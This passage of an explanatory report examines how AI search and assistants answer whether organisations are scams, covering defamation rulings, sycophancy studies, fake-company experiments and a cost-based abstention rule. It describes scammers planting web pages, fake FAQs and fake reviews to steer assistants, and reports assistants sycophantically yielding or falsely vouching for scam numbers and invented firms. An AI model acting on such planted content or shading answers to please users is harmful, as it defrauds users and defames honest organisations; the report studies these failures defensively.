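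Nielsen said that once customers see a red flag like this, it is "damn near impossible to win them back". Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) describes a letter claiming more than $24 million in damages, in a Minnesota case against Google that appears to be this one. That is the company's own figure, and the company would have to show that customers left because of the AI's answers, which is hard when most people never explain why they didn't buy.

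In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to state court. The judge ruled that Google had waited too long to move the case to federal court after the letter showed that it qualified. The ruling has no bearing on whether the statements were defamatory.

### The same error under different laws

How much a disclaimer protects an AI company depends a good deal on where the company is sued. In the US case *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025, partly because it found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned that it could not open the link to the lawsuit, OpenAI told users that ChatGPT's answers could be wrong, and the journalist soon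 found that the accusation was false and never published it.

The Georgia and Munich courts were considering different readers, so their rulings are less opposed than they look. The Georgia court considered one sceptical journalist who had the real lawsuit to hand. The Munich court considered an average person glancing at search results, who is much more like the donor asking about Tarnmoor.

The laws differ as well. Walters wanted damages, and the Georgia court found that he had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss. The Munich companies only wanted Google to stop. German law does not require fault for such an order, as LG München I notes, so Google's care in designing the feature was largely irrelevant.

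American courts haven't settled the matter. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google for $15 million in October 2025 over statements he says its AI made up. Google's attempt to end the case early failed in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck still has to prove his claims.

In German courts, the outcome has depended mostly on whether the AI Overview was wrong. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* recounts a September 2025 case in which plastic surgeons complained to a Frankfurt court about an overview on a medical procedure. The court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for an incorrect overview, but it dismissed the case because this one, read in full, wasn't false.

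Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled more favourably to Google. A perfume company had objected to AI answers that listed cheaper imitations of its brands. In LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026), the judges held that Google was not using the trademarks in its own commercial communication and only provided the technical means of presenting other people's content.

Lawyers disagree about how far the two rulings conflict. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) argues that the courts hold markedly different views of what a search engine is, and that Berlin's is closer to how AI search works in practice. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that the rulings can be reconciled, because the Berlin answers largely stayed within the linked search results and the Munich ones went beyond them. The second reading seems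 more convincing, because the trademark question of whether Google was promoting its own goods is different from the question of whether it made a false statement about someone.

Grünecker also warns that treating every AI answer as the provider's own statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation. This is a serious objection here, because if an AI company can be sued for false accusations but rarely for false reassurance, its safest legal course is to say nothing bad about anyone, and users would lose warnings about real frauds. But under the Munich reasoning, Google could still have reported that some customers complained about undelivered subscriptions, provided it described the complaints as unverified and did not add another company's misdeeds.

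### Does the wording of the question change the answer?

The Munich overviews began with "Yes", as if the user had asked a question and expected that answer. But the judgment doesn't report the results of a neutrally worded search for the shop, so we can't tell how much of the error was due to the wording. A similar overview might have appeared anyway, since the pages about the other firms were already on the web.

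Experiments on other subjects show that the wording of a question can greatly affect the answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic asked several assistants factual questions, and in some versions the user added a guess but said they weren't sure. A wrong guess lowered accuracy by up to 27%. People who rate answers sometimes prefer agreeable ones to correct ones, which is one reason training can produce sycophancy.

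In 2025, Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers. The models gave way and switched to a wrong answer in about 15% of cases, but they moved towards a correct one nearly three times as often, so giving way is not always a fault. An assistant should change its mind when a user gives a good reason, such as a link to a regulator's warning.

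A false premise can also mislead a model that has the knowledge to reject it. In another 2025 study, Shan Chen and colleagues asked models to write a message telling people that a drug had new side effects and that they should take a second drug instead. The request made no sense because the "second" drug was the same drug under another name. Three OpenAI models complied every time. They refused far more often when the instructions allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first.

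None of these three studies included questions about organisations, so none compared answers to "Is X a scam?" with answers to "Is X legitimate?" They also used older models, and a current assistant may be less easily swayed. The closest evidence on names is Jung and Gonen's result for questions that assume something exists.

A user's suggestion that an organisation is a scam probably influences a model most when the organisation is obscure. A model with a lot of information about a famous charity can weigh it against the suggestion. It has almost no information about Tarnmoor, so the word "scam" may look like the most informative part of the conversation.

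Donors sometimes supply real evidence, such as "They phoned and told me to pay within the hour", and the assistant should take that into account. The word "scam" alone is very weak evidence, because careful people ask the question about honest organisations too, and some people ask it only because autocomplete suggested it.

Asking the question in both directions can show whether wording has distorted an answer. An organisation cannot be both fraudulent and honest in the same sense, so the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. Suppose the assistant gives a 40% chance that Tarnmoor is fraudulent when the donor asks whether it is a scam, and a 95% chance that it is honest when the donor asks whether it is legitimate. Those figures add up to 135%, so if the evidence was the same both times, at least 35 points came from the donor's wording.

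With retrieval, however, the evidence often differs because the two questions can bring back different pages. A search for "Tarnmoor scam" favours complaints and warnings about similarly named charities, while one for "Tarnmoor legitimate" may favour Tarnmoor's own account of itself. An assistant that faithfully summarises each lopsided set of results can therefore contradict itself without being sycophantic. Searching for "Tarnmoor" alone as well would reduce the problem, as would discarding any accusation whose source does not mention the organisation.

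## How do fake organisations come to be called legitimate?

When a search finds only an organisation's own website, an assistant can present the organisation's claims as established facts. Google's AI Overview did this in 2026 with a Texas company that had a real registration and a fictional website. Shopping tests and experiments with invented companies have found related errors, but most tested recommendations rather than direct questions about legitimacy.

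### A storage company with 850 employees

In mid-2026, reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, were investigating America First Refining, a Texas refinery start-up. They had concluded that its chief executive was struggling to fund even one project. Then they looked up Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, another company he had incorporated. Its apparent website described a multinational with more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of oil storage across six hubs. The reporters wondered whether they had missed a major business and began checking.

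| What the reporters did | What they found | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for the executives by name | No trace of them | Little for the common names, more for the distinctive one |
| Followed the links to their LinkedIn profiles | Dead links | The website's own evidence for its staff was missing |
| Searched for the Texas phone numbers | The same numbers listed for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office | The numbers were probably copied or made up |
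| Called the numbers in Texas, the Netherlands, Singapore and China | All dead | No sign of a working office in any of those places |
| Read the website's source code | A placeholder inviting the user to request a feature "in your next prompt" | An AI tool had probably built the site |
| Looked up the domain registration | A 2026 domain, traced to Hostinger, which sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month | The website was new and cheap to make |
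| Emailed the press contact | The emails bounced | Nobody was answering for the company |

An honest small firm could fail several of these checks, since many use cheap website builders and some have staff with no online profile. But a company with 850 employees and terminals on several continents would almost certainly have left independent traces, so finding none was strong evidence against the description.

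ProPublica concluded that the limited liability company was real but that everything on the website appeared to be fictional. It could not find out who built the site or why, and it doesn't report that anyone lost money. A lawyer for America First supplied a letter demanding that the site remove the firm's office address and denying any connection with it. After ProPublica got in touch, Hostinger suspended the site, citing violations of its terms of service.

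When a reporter searched for "what is Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals", Google's AI Overview produced a long answer that seemed to confirm the company's credentials. The reporter also searched for an industry award that the company's website claimed it had won. The AI Overview named Brownsville among "recent notable recipients" and praised its rapid expansion.

Google replied that AI Overviews provide reliable information for the vast majority of queries, but that for uncommon search terms "there might not be high quality information published". That is a fair explanation of the error, but it also means the problem will keep coming up, because an obscure organisation's name is always an uncommon search term.

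### When self-description looks like confirmation

Google hasn't explained how its system wrote those two answers, but it probably retrieved pages that matched the query and summarised them. For an obscure name, the best match is usually the organisation's own website. The model can easily drop the attribution when it summarises, so that "Brownsville says it has 850 employees" becomes "Brownsville has 850 employees". A user who reads the second version may assume that Google has checked the figure.

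The search for the award probably made this worse. The website may have been the only page that linked Brownsville to the award, in which case both answers came from one source. The search still seemed like an independent check, because a magazine's list of winners would be good evidence if it existed.

Suppose an article by an independent journalist is three times as likely to exist if a company is honest as if it is fraudulent. Three such articles, if they are independent of each other, multiply the odds of honesty by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Flattering claims on the company's own website are about equally likely either way, so neither they nor three pages that copy them change the odds much. An assistant that mistakes the copies for independent articles would overstate the odds of honesty by a factor of about 27.

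Some AI products may be more exposed than others. The marketing agency Fractl analysed 11,573 AI answers to shopping questions for *AI recommends whoever the rest of the web is already writing about* (2026). ChatGPT and Perplexity relied on independent reviews and comparison sites, while Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode relied far more on pages owned by brands and vendors. The questions asked for recommendations in a product category, so the pattern could differ when someone searches for one company by name.

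### "Indeed a legitimate Facebook support number"

The Brownsville searches were about what the company was. In an older case, closer to this report's question, a user asked directly whether something was genuine and the assistant wrongly said yes.

In 2024 Dave Gaudreau, a former provincial politician in Manitoba, wanted help moving his Facebook app to a new phone. He found a support number through Google but suspected a scam, so he pasted it into Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook Messenger, and asked "is it a Facebook help line?" Meta AI replied that it was "indeed a legitimate Facebook support number" and that Meta listed it as a contact, according to *Man caught in scam after AI told him fake Facebook customer support* (Willison, 2024).

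Meta offers no telephone support to users, according to heise's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters*. The person who answered persuaded Gaudreau to install an app, and the scammers then bought a $500 gift card through his PayPal account. They also tried to buy Bitcoin with his credit card, but his bank blocked the payment. PayPal refunded the $500. Meta told the Canadian broadcaster CBC, which reported the story, that it could not verify the false answer and that Meta AI "can sometimes provide incorrect information".

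Willison calls the answer a total hallucination, meaning that Meta AI made it up. Meta AI could also have picked it up from a scammer's page, since scammers had been circulating fake Facebook support numbers for years. NPR (2017) gave one of these numbers to Pindrop, a company that investigates phone fraud, and a Pindrop researcher who called it reached a man posing as a Facebook employee. The published accounts of Meta AI's answer don't show which explanation is right.

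Either way, Meta's own help pages would have been the right place to check. What an unknown organisation says about itself on its website is poor evidence of whether it is honest, but a known organisation's website is usually the best evidence of whether a phone number or web address belongs to it.

### Fake shops in shopping advice

Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, tested how often assistants send shoppers to risky websites. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including where to buy their products and whether they had regional websites. Two rounds produced 6,795 answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a brand, sold suspected counterfeits or used an abandoned domain. An abandoned domain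 may be harmless, but a scammer could take it over later.

Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that 57% of the answers with a risky site recommended shopping there, 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. So about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site (57% of the 9% that contained one). ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers with a risky site.

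Here too, obscurity made things worse, with risky links about twice as common for small brands as for well-known ones. They appeared in 16% of answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery, and the assistants sometimes made up regional websites for brands that had none. In one answer, Perplexity called an unrelated website the official store of Stüssy, a clothing brand, and guaranteed that the goods sold there were authentic.

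Podqi benefits commercially if this problem looks large, and its broad definition of "risky" raises the numbers. The overall rate fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second round later the same month, so any single figure may soon be out of date. Google and OpenAI responded that they were continuing to improve accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its strong results in independent tests and acknowledged that no system is perfectly accurate.

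Ask Silver, which runs a free scam checker, also found through its users that AI search was recommending clones of real shops' websites, which took payment for goods that never arrived. National Trading Standards' statement *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* lists five of the fake addresses, four of which imitate Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer. Ask Silver's data suggest that the clones get hundreds of visitors a day from AI recommendations, but the statement doesn't give the proportion of questions that led to one. It also advises shoppers to use Ask Silver's checker, so the company stands to benefit from the publicity.

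Some assistants can now make the purchase as well. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) tested nine models in 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs, though Claude Opus never did.

Recommending a shop is a different task from judging whether a named shop is legitimate, so these rates can't be assumed to apply to both. An assistant recommending shops can leave out a doubtful one with little loss to the user, but when a user asks about Tarnmoor, the assistant has to address Tarnmoor. The error rate for that question could be lower, because the question alerts the assistant to possible fraud, or higher, because a search for an obscure name may return only the organisation's own pages.

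### How planted pages influence answers

National Trading Standards, which coordinates consumer protection work in England and Wales, says the fake shops appear in ChatGPT because of "poisoning", in which criminals insert malicious documents into a model's training data. It cites a 2025 study by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, which found that a small number of documents can be enough to poison a model, but gives no evidence that the fake shops reached ChatGPT this way. Retrieval is a simpler explanation, since a fake shop only has to turn up in a live search.

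Aurascape, an AI security company, says AI assistants give out fake customer service numbers because they retrieve web pages planted by scammers, Gizmodo reports. The scammers write pages that match the questions people are likely to ask, in a format that a model can easily summarise. They put these pages on hacked government and university websites, or on platforms such as YouTube and Yelp where anyone can post. The assistant then finds the page and repeats the number, without any change to the model itself. In Aurascape's tests, both Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews gave out scam numbers.

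Gizmodo could not reproduce the error. When it asked Perplexity for the Emirates airline's phone number, Perplexity declined to give one, said that many of the numbers online belonged to third parties, and referred the reporter to the airline's website. TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* reports that Google has removed fake numbers that the *Washington Post* brought to its attention. OpenAI said that some of the pages behind one fake number had gone offline, but that its systems can take time to reflect such changes.

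*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes an experiment with planted false pages. Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, including tools that monitor what AI says about brands. Makosiewicz first used AI to build a website, in about an hour, for Xarumei, an invented maker of luxury paperweights. Makosiewicz then asked eight AI products 56 questions that assumed things that had never happened, such as a celebrity endorsement.

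At this stage the website was the only source, and several products answered well. The two ChatGPT models got 53 or 54 of the questions right. Gemini and Google's AI Mode often didn't treat Xarumei as real, and Claude kept answering that the brand didn't exist. Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi.

Makosiewicz then added an official FAQ to the website and planted three fake sources that contradicted both the FAQ and each other: a glossy blog post, a Reddit thread by a supposed insider and an article on Medium, a site where anyone can publish. The Medium article was the most effective. Makosiewicz presented it as an investigation that debunked the blog's most obvious lies, which made its own false claims more believable. Gemini had earlier expressed doubt that the brand existed, but now described a firm in Portland with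 about nine employees. Grok called Xarumei "a legitimate small business". The planted claims appeared in 37–39% of answers from models such as Gemini and Perplexity but in under 7% of those from the ChatGPT models, which cited the FAQ in 84% of answers.

Makosiewicz treats the FAQ as the truth and the ChatGPT models as the most robust. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* describes a critique by Roger Montti of *Search Engine Journal*, who argued that Ahrefs had missed the real significance of its results. An invented brand has none of the outside signals a real one would have, so the models had no good reason to prefer its FAQ.

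When Makosiewicz asked ChatGPT about a rumoured lawsuit, it replied that, according to the official FAQ, the rumour was false. Relying on the FAQ could be a serious mistake for someone checking for a scam, because a fraudulent Tarnmoor could publish the same denial. An assistant that trusts an organisation's own pages will make the Brownsville error, and one that trusts any page from elsewhere will accept the fake investigation on Medium. The assistant needs to work out whether a page's author is independent of the organisation, which a different web address doesn't establish.

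Assistants do better when good sources exist. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, run with the news-rating company NewsGuard, that used 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, though some of the AI summaries in search engines were less reliable. This is probably in part because journalists write about state propaganda, so a search can find pages that contradict it. Journalists don't write about a small fake charity until somebody has lost money.

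### Companies that never existed

The largest of these experiments on invented companies is Fractl's *Where AI recommendations actually come from* (2026). Fractl gave nine models a shopping question and six search results, each about a different company. Five of the companies were real competitors, and the sixth was either a real company, such as the software firm Attio, or one that Fractl had just invented, such as "Vantreno". Fractl has published its data and discloses that the research supports tools it sells.

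Fractl also varied where the sixth result appeared, whether it was a bland listing or a glowing review, and which instructions came with the results. The default instruction was "here are search results you may use". A sceptical version told the model to recommend only providers it was confident existed. Fractl ran each model 672 times.

| Model | Recommended the invented company, default instruction (%) | Recommended it, sceptical instruction (%) |
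|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 94–100 | 78 |
| DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94–100 | 0–4 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 | 56–65 | 0–4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 31 | 0–4 |

Under the default instruction, Fable 5 listed the invented company in 31% of runs. In the other 69% it left the company off and explained why. In its report on the study, ConsumerAffairs overstated this result by writing that Fable 5 "consistently" identified the company as unverifiable.

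When Fractl asked Claude Haiku to answer from memory about 12 invented companies, it never claimed to recognise one in 48 attempts. But when an invented company appeared in the search results, Haiku recommended it at least 94% of the time. The two tests used different questions, so they aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that a single search result can override the caution a model shows when it relies on memory.

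The sceptical instruction seems easy to add and effective, but it also made some of the mid-range models stop recommending real companies that were fairly obscure. The newest models still recommended the real small brands 96–100% of the time, which Fractl takes to mean that they reject companies they can't verify rather than obscure ones. That distinction doesn't help Tarnmoor, which is too obscure to verify. Attio is small beside its biggest rivals, but it is well documented online. An honest Tarnmoor would look just like Vantreno, with one page online and nothing in the model's memory. Leaving it off a shopping list is reasonable, but telling a donor that it may not exist comes close to a false accusation.

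### Testing the defences

Giving more weight to independent sources is a natural defence, and Fractl's experiment offers some indirect evidence for it. When Fractl moved a real company's result to last place and turned it into a glowing review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the company first in 35 of 48 runs, while Fable 5 did so in none of 46. In one answer, Fable 5 wrote that the praise came from "a single review-style result rather than independent sources". But every company had exactly one page, so Fractl didn't test whether a second, independent page would have changed the answer, or whether a second planted page would have misled the model.

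Neither Fractl nor Makosiewicz varied the age or ownership of the pages to see whether models would take either into account. Researchers can measure both, as Chen, Wang and colleagues did in *Navigating the Shift*. They compared the sources of AI answers with Google's search results and found significant differences in how recent the information was and in whether it came from brands, independent media or social media. They didn't test whether filtering by age or ownership would keep fake organisations out of AI answers.

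A domain's age is most useful when the assistant compares it with what the organisation claims. Checking it would have helped with Brownsville, whose global business supposedly employed hundreds of people but whose domain dated from the same year. It would help less with Tarnmoor, because an honest new charity also has a new website. Scammers can also get around a simple age check by taking over an abandoned domain with a long history.

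Ownership is harder to establish. ProPublica used the domain record to trace the Brownsville site to its hosting company, Hostinger, but not to the person who created it. A scammer can also publish several pages under different names. The reputation of the site where a page appears isn't a safe substitute, because Aurascape found scam numbers on hacked government and university sites.

Even so, an assistant can usually identify the pages that an organisation openly controls, set them aside and see what remains. For Brownsville, that would have left little more than a company registration, which doesn't support the claim of 850 employees, and for Tarnmoor it leaves nothing. The assistant can still report that Tarnmoor describes itself as a charity, as long as it adds that it found no independent confirmation.

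## When should the assistant give a verdict, and when should it decline to?

An assistant can report what Tarnmoor says about itself, and add that it found no independent confirmation, without saying whether Tarnmoor is a scam. Its policy could be never to judge named organisations, always to give a calibrated estimate, or to report the evidence and leave the judgement to the user.

### Three policies

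One argument against ever giving a verdict is that an assistant can't investigate an accusation the way a newspaper can. A newspaper that calls a charity fraudulent has usually seen documents, put the accusation to the charity and waited for a reply. An assistant answers within seconds, based on a few web pages. If it wrongly calls a charity a scam, it may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks, and the charity may never learn why its donations stopped.

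One advantage of refusing all requests for a verdict is that a refusal then implies nothing about the particular organisation. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that putting warnings on some fake news headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. If an assistant warns about some organisations and not others, users may likewise take the lack of a warning as a sign that an organisation is legitimate.

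An assistant that refuses to give a verdict on any organisation must answer a question about one whose founders are in prison for fraud the same way it answers a question about a village choir's roof appeal. That seems indefensible when the convictions are public record.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the best case for always giving an estimate. They argue that a model which must either answer or abstain withholds a lot of correct information, because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones rather poorly. In their simulation, the model was well calibrated and wrong 25% of the time, and a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 71% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 5% by declining the questions it was least confident about meant discarding 52% of the right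 answers. Even if the 71% rose to 85%, the top of the range they found in the literature, the loss would be about 28%. They would rather the model answered with a hedge that matches its confidence, as a good doctor separates a diagnosis from a hunch.

That argument is persuasive for the questions Yona and colleagues had in mind, which have clear factual answers, such as which television station first showed a programme, but it doesn't apply well to Tarnmoor. They want the hedge to reflect the model's internal state, so "I am uncertain" means that the model might well answer differently if asked again. A model could answer "probably legitimate" every time someone asks about Tarnmoor, and accurately report high confidence, without any evidence about Tarnmoor. At most, it could give the share of similar charities that are fraudulent, and publishing that figure beside one charity's name could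 drive away many of its donors.

Reporting the evidence avoids this and lets the user apply what they already know. The donor may know how Tarnmoor got in touch, or have a friend who volunteers there. The user can also catch errors more easily, for example by opening a cited article and seeing that it concerns some other company. People seem to want evidence they can check. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI. Reading the AI's sources was among their most common ways of checking an answer, while asking the AI how confident it was ranked among the least common.

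Users may weigh the evidence worse than the model would. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers and explanations from three older models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people scored about 0.6 at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. Users may also not open the sources. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees admitted to skipping them when in a rush, and many scammers try to rush people.

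Each policy fails in some cases, and mostly in different ones. Reporting the evidence without giving a verdict suits Tarnmoor, but an assistant that did this for a convicted fraudster would be strangely evasive. An assistant could combine the policies if it could tell how much evidence is enough for a verdict.

### A rule for when to decline

C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a version of this problem, in which a pattern-recognition system may decline to classify an item. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining, the system should name a class only if the probability of that class exceeds 1 − *c*. For example, if the penalty for declining is 0.2, the system needs to be more than 80% sure.

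That version treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. For scams they differ, so let *p* be the probability that the organisation is a scam, and let *A*, *R* and *N* be the costs of a false accusation, a false reassurance and no verdict. The expected cost of each response is then:

- accuse: (1 − *p*) × *A*, because an accusation does harm only if the organisation is honest
- reassure: *p* × *R*, because reassurance does harm only if the organisation is a scam
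- give no verdict: *N*, either way

Accusing does less expected harm than giving no verdict when (1 − *p*) × *A* is less than *N*, which means *p* > 1 − *N*/*A*. Reassuring does less expected harm when *p* × *R* is less than *N*, which means *p* < *N*/*R*. The assistant should abstain when *p* is between those two thresholds.

If *A* is 20, *R* is 50 and *N* is 1, the assistant should call an organisation a scam only if *p* is above 0.95, and legitimate only if *p* is below 0.02. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The table shows how far the thresholds move when the values change.

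| Situation | *A* | *R* | *N* | Accuse above | Reassure below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20 | 50 | 1 | 95% | 2% |
| A false accusation could close the charity | 100 | 50 | 1 | 99% | 2% |
| The user would be paying with life savings | 20 | 500 | 1 | 95% | 0.2% |
| The user badly needs an answer | 20 | 50 | 5 | 75% | 10% |
| Only the user's own losses count | 2 | 50 | 1 | 50% | 2% |

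The most important row is the last, where a donor wrongly avoids an honest Tarnmoor. The donor loses almost nothing, and nearly all the harm falls on Tarnmoor, which isn't part of the conversation. An assistant that considered only its user's interests would therefore call an organisation a scam even if the chance of that were only about 50%. It has reason to require stronger evidence only if it also counts the harm to the organisation.

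*N*, the penalty for declining, also varies from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule that allows for this. The penalty is low for a donor who can wait a week and higher for someone with a banking app open. It also falls when the assistant declines but offers evidence and a next step, so an assistant that does this can decline more often. If *N* went above about 14 in the starting example, the two thresholds would cross and declining would never be the best choice.

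The rule's main weakness is that it needs a good estimate of *p*. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that exact probabilities are impossible to get in practice and that the costs are usually unknown too. It proposes a method that limits how often a system may decline. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the probabilities contain errors. An assistant's estimate for an obscure charity will contain large errors, so 0.95 and 0.02 are best read as a rough guide to how sure the assistant should be before giving a verdict. Developers could use the same costs to set rewards during training, but they too would need some idea of *p*.

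### Moving the odds on Tarnmoor

If 10% of organisations like Tarnmoor are scams, the starting odds that Tarnmoor is one are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if Tarnmoor is a scam divided by the probability of seeing it if Tarnmoor is honest.

Suppose the assistant searches for complaints about the eight-month-old charity and finds none. This is likely even if the charity is a scam, because it may not have many victims yet, and some of them won't have noticed. If the chance of finding no complaints is 80% for a scam and 95% for an honest charity, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and the probability of a scam falls from 10% to about 8.6%. The donor learns almost nothing from "I found no complaints", even though it sounds reassuring.

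A regulator's warning would be stronger evidence. If regulators had warned about 20% of scams of this kind and wrongly warned about 0.1% of honest charities, a warning would be 200 times as likely for a scam as for an honest charity. It would raise the odds of a scam from 1:9 to about 22:1, a probability of 95.7%, which is just above the threshold for an accusation.

The 95.7% probability of a scam is high enough for a verdict, but it assumes that the warning is about this Tarnmoor. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of the match and would put the probability at 10% without the warning. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 95.7% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 87%, which is too low for a verdict, so the assistant should report the warning without giving its own. Doubt about which organisation a warning refers to can therefore rule out a verdict even when the evidence is otherwise excellent, and checking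 an address or registration number may be more useful than another ten search results.

The assistant also needs strong evidence to reassure the user. To lower the probability that a charity is a scam from 10% to below 2%, it needs evidence at least 5.4 times as likely from an honest charity as from a scam. A lack of complaints is only about 1.2 times as likely with an honest charity as with a scam.

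All of this depends on the starting figure, known as the prior.

| Prior chance of a scam | After finding no complaints | After a regulator's warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 66.9% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 91.3% |
| 10% | 8.6% | 95.7% |
| 56% | 51.7% | 99.6% |

The top row shows why the cost rule is not enough on its own. With a prior of 1%, *p* is below 2% before the assistant has looked at anything, so under the rule it would call every unknown charity legitimate. It would be right 99 times in 100, but it would miss every scam, and those are the charities users most need to hear about. A user who reads "Tarnmoor is legitimate" will also assume that somebody checked Tarnmoor. A sensible extra condition is that a verdict either way must rest on some evidence about the organisation itself.

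### Why the prior is hard to set

Many people ask whether a charity is a scam because something about it already bothered them. Scams are therefore probably much more common among the organisations people ask about than among organisations in general, so the fraud rate across all charities is probably too low to use as a prior.

Reddit posts give a rough idea of how much higher it could be. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, collected posts from early 2024 that users of a scam forum had tagged "Is this a scam?". Of the 1,270 they could use, they labelled 716 as scams, 118 as clean and 436 as uncertain, meaning even an expert couldn't decide without more information. So between 56% and 91% were scams, depending on how many of the uncertain cases were.

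Those posts mostly concern suspicious messages, and people who post on a scam forum are more worried than most. The 56% is therefore no better than the 10% as a starting estimate of the chance that Tarnmoor is a scam, and the real figure could lie outside that range. That chance also depends on how the user came across the organisation, since one that cold-called them is more likely to be a scam than one they found through a friend.

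The assistant may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose it starts at 56% because worried people tend to ask about scams, then raises the figure again because the user mentions a pushy phone call. The call could be why the user was worried, in which case the assistant has already counted it in the 56%.

Because the priors are so uncertain, an assistant would be unwise to give a verdict that depends on one. A practical test is to try a low prior and a high one and see whether the answer changes. After a regulator's warning, *p* is at least 91% across the bottom three rows of the table, so the assistant can at least speak strongly. After a search that found no complaints, *p* ranges from 4% to 52%, so any verdict would depend on the choice of prior.

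### What people hear in a hedge

A hedged answer seems useful in the wide range between the thresholds, but it works only if people understand roughly what the assistant means.

People notice hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of the time with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 100% of the time with "I know it's". Every percentage the paper lists is a multiple of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 responses, but the gap is too wide to be noise.

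Lowering trust helps only if trust falls further for wrong answers than for right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this with 210 people, who read exchanges from a puzzle game and judged whether a player had placed the right piece. After generic messages, people put the chance of a correct move at 77.6 out of 100 on average and rated right and wrong moves the same. After hedged messages, the average fell to 56.1, and right moves scored 27.7 points higher than wrong ones. However, messages that described the move in more detail without hedging also produced a gap, of 16.8 points. A "self-hedged" version sounded just as unsure as the hedged one but produced a gap of only 8.8 points. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving people something specific to judge.

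Steyvers and colleagues also found that people's confidence in a model's answers followed the wording when explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's real confidence, people got better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers to the questions didn't improve, probably because they had no other knowledge to fall back on. Tarnmoor's donor could easily be in the same position, knowing that the assistant is unsure but not what to do about it.

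Longer explanations also made people more confident without making them any better at spotting errors. A long, neat summary of Tarnmoor's website might reassure a donor simply because it is long.

Ideally, a hedge would prompt the user to check the answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, looked for this effect as 192 people answered hard medical questions with an AI's help. Some saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, others a score for each step of the reasoning, and others highlights on uncertain words. Scores for each step made people search the web and open links less often, as if the scores were a substitute for checking. Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

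None of these experiments involved questions about organisations or put anyone's savings at risk, so they are only a guide to how people read hedges.

### Empty hedges, insinuations and numbers

"I can't be certain that Tarnmoor is legitimate, so please do your own research" is an empty hedge, because it would be just as true of the Red Cross. Even an informative hedge may not be enough. *U-Lens* (2026) notes that users still have to work out which uncertain parts of the answer matter and what to do next.

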